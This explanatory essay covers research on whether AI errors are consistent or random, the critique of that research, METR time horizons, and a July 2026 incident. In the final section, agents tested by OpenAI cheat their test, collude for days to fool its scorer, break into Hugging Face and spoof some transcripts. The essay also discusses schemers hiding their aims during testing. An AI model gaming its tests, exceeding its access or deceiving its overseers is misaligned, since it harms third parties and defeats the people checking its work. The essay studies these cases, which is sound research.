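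When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chances to find and correct its mistakes.

Averaging several answers helped more. With o4-mini, averaging over E runs cut the variance to about 1/E and left the bias unchanged. If the squared bias and the variance both start at 0.1, averaging four runs lowers the variance to 0.025 and its share of the total from 50% to 20%. But an agent that acts in the world often can't do this, because the results of actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

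### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on general-knowledge questions. They grouped the questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. The share of their error that came from variance fell on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones. The results for the hardest questions were very noisy.

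The variance share can rise even when a model's answers vary less. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.6 and a variance of 0.3, and a large one has 0.2 for both. The large model has less of both, but its variance share is 50%, compared with 33% for the small one. Something like this happened on the hardest questions, where bias fell faster with size than variance did.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the "Hot Mess" paper's summary emphasises the cases in which larger models had a higher variance share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for instance, the share fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers replied that the overall picture depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that greater intelligence doesn't consistently lower the variance share. The critic and the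 researcher hold similar views. The results support neither the original conjecture that smarter systems are generally less consistent nor its opposite.

### Networks trained to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function. The function was

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b),

a bowl in four dimensions with its lowest point at b. The matrix A made the bowl curve 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes the route to the bottom harder to follow. The researchers generated 20,000 example paths and trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to write out each next step as a string of digits. Each network then started from 4,096 points and followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps.

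Larger networks finished closer to the bottom. As networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of their error. The researchers conclude that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

The critic answers that the small networks had a large bias because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming for some other point. If so, we can't learn from the experiment whether a capable system would first acquire the right goal or the skill to pursue it. The variance is also hard to compare with the variance in the other experiments. These networks always wrote their most likely next digit, so a given starting point always led to the same finish. The variance therefore came from differences between starting points, and even a perfectly repeatable network could have a high variance share.

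### Inconsistent goals or unreliable work

The most important criticism concerns the word "incoherence", Hägele and colleagues' original name for the variance share. The critic imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, but the total error is so small that the model could pursue a goal very effectively. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has a variance share of zero.

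The software repairs illustrate the problem. Unit tests, small programs that check whether the software works, decide whether a repair has succeeded. If a model's repairs pass a certain test with probability p, then

- error = 1 − p
- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)

On a single test, the variance share is p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p, the pass rate. A model that improves from passing a test 10% of the time to 90% therefore raises its variance share on that test from 10% to 90%, even though its work has become far more reliable. Over many tests, the variance share is the chance that the model would pass a test it has failed if it tried again. This is useful for deciding whether to retry, but a low share could mean either that the model has the wrong goal or that it can't do the work.

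A high variance share may still be weak evidence against a fixed wrong goal as the cause of failure. Another commenter on the critique argues that a skilled agent with such a goal should fail the same way each time, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran past the coin. If most of a model's failures disappear on a second attempt, a fixed wrong goal probably didn't cause them.

This reasoning doesn't cover a schemer, which behaves well in tests to keep its influence. The researchers reply that scheming would count as bias, since a schemer consistently brings about an outcome nobody intended. That is true once the schemer acts on its aim. During testing, however, it gives the answers its testers want, and its few errors could be ordinary slips that are mostly variance rather than bias.

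Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". They also agreed that some of their statements about superintelligence went too far. In their revised blog post, they describe the effect of longer reasoning as their most robust finding and call the effect of intelligence inconsistent. They also acknowledge that their method needs a known right answer, which limits what it can measure about open-ended goals.

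The researchers still think the split between consistent and inconsistent errors matters. AI companies work hard to reduce total error, but they don't train models to make the remaining errors one kind or the other. The researchers also trust measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to future systems. Nobody has yet shown that this trend continues in much more capable models.

The safety questions come closest to measuring goals. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every run. If such answers express a preference, the model had no settled preference about being disconnected. But the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set. Like the preference measurements discussed earlier, it also covers a model's statements rather than its actions.

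### What longer tasks require

The total error limits the length of task a model can finish. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this length with a 50% time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes half the time a task that takes a skilled person one hour. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

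A rough calculation indicates how much more reliable the models have become. Suppose a model has a constant chance q of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work. If it completes half of all tasks that take T minutes, then

(1 − q)ᵀ = 0.5.

For a horizon of 3.5 minutes, q is about 18%, and for 320 minutes it is about 0.2%. Real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, so the chance isn't really constant. But the figures are compatible with Hägele and colleagues' results, because mistakes can become much rarer while the remaining ones become less repeatable.

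Finishing a long task also requires some consistency of purpose, because an agent whose goal changes partway through will undo its own work. One commenter on the critique argues that solving new problems through long chains of steps depends on this consistency, and that AI companies are deliberately training for it. Growing time horizons are therefore good evidence that models increasingly pursue one aim throughout a task.

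Results from tests like METR's are not evidence that a model ranks world states the same way across tasks. Suppose an agent spends Monday making a program faster because its user asked for speed. On Tuesday, another user asks for code that is easier to read, and the agent removes most of Monday's improvements. A test like METR's would record two successes, because the agent completed both tasks. Over the two days, the agent has gone round in a circle like the traveller in the taxi, but no one measured its performance across both days.

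Longer tasks require an agent to be consistent for longer. A system that ran a company for a year would have to make many trade-offs, such as speed against readability, in much the same way throughout the year. If companies select systems for work on that scale, they will select for something closer to a general ranking of outcomes, though still only those that matter to the company.

### What the July 2026 incident can show

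In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI to find out what the agents had been doing. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents, about 1,200 of them, had found a general way to cheat on their test. They then worked together for days to get the test's scorer to accept their cheats.

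The agents' motive wasn't obvious from the break-in, which fits two different explanations. An early report, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, relays OpenAI's account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. According to noze's online summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents wanted to understand how the scorer worked. The agents' own records are also an imperfect guide to their motive, since noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

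This single incident shows that many agents can pursue a shared aim for several days, which counts against any claim that AI behaviour always becomes inconsistent on long tasks. The aim seems to have come from the test, because an agent trying to score well has a reason to study the scorer. Hägele and colleagues allow for failures like this one. They expect that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistently pursuing it could come to account for most of a capable model's errors.

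The incident can't show how common such persistence is, because agents that lose track of what they are doing seldom manage to break into another company, so investigators mostly hear about agents that stay on task. It also provides little evidence about whether these agents would have pursued the same aim in a different task. According to noze, about 700 of them took part in the attack, and the rest may have had different aims or only different opportunities.

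METR wants AI companies to log incidents of this kind, and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones and how training produced those motives. Finding that one model pursued the same unintended aim in many unrelated tasks would be much better evidence of a stable ranking of world states than any single break-in.
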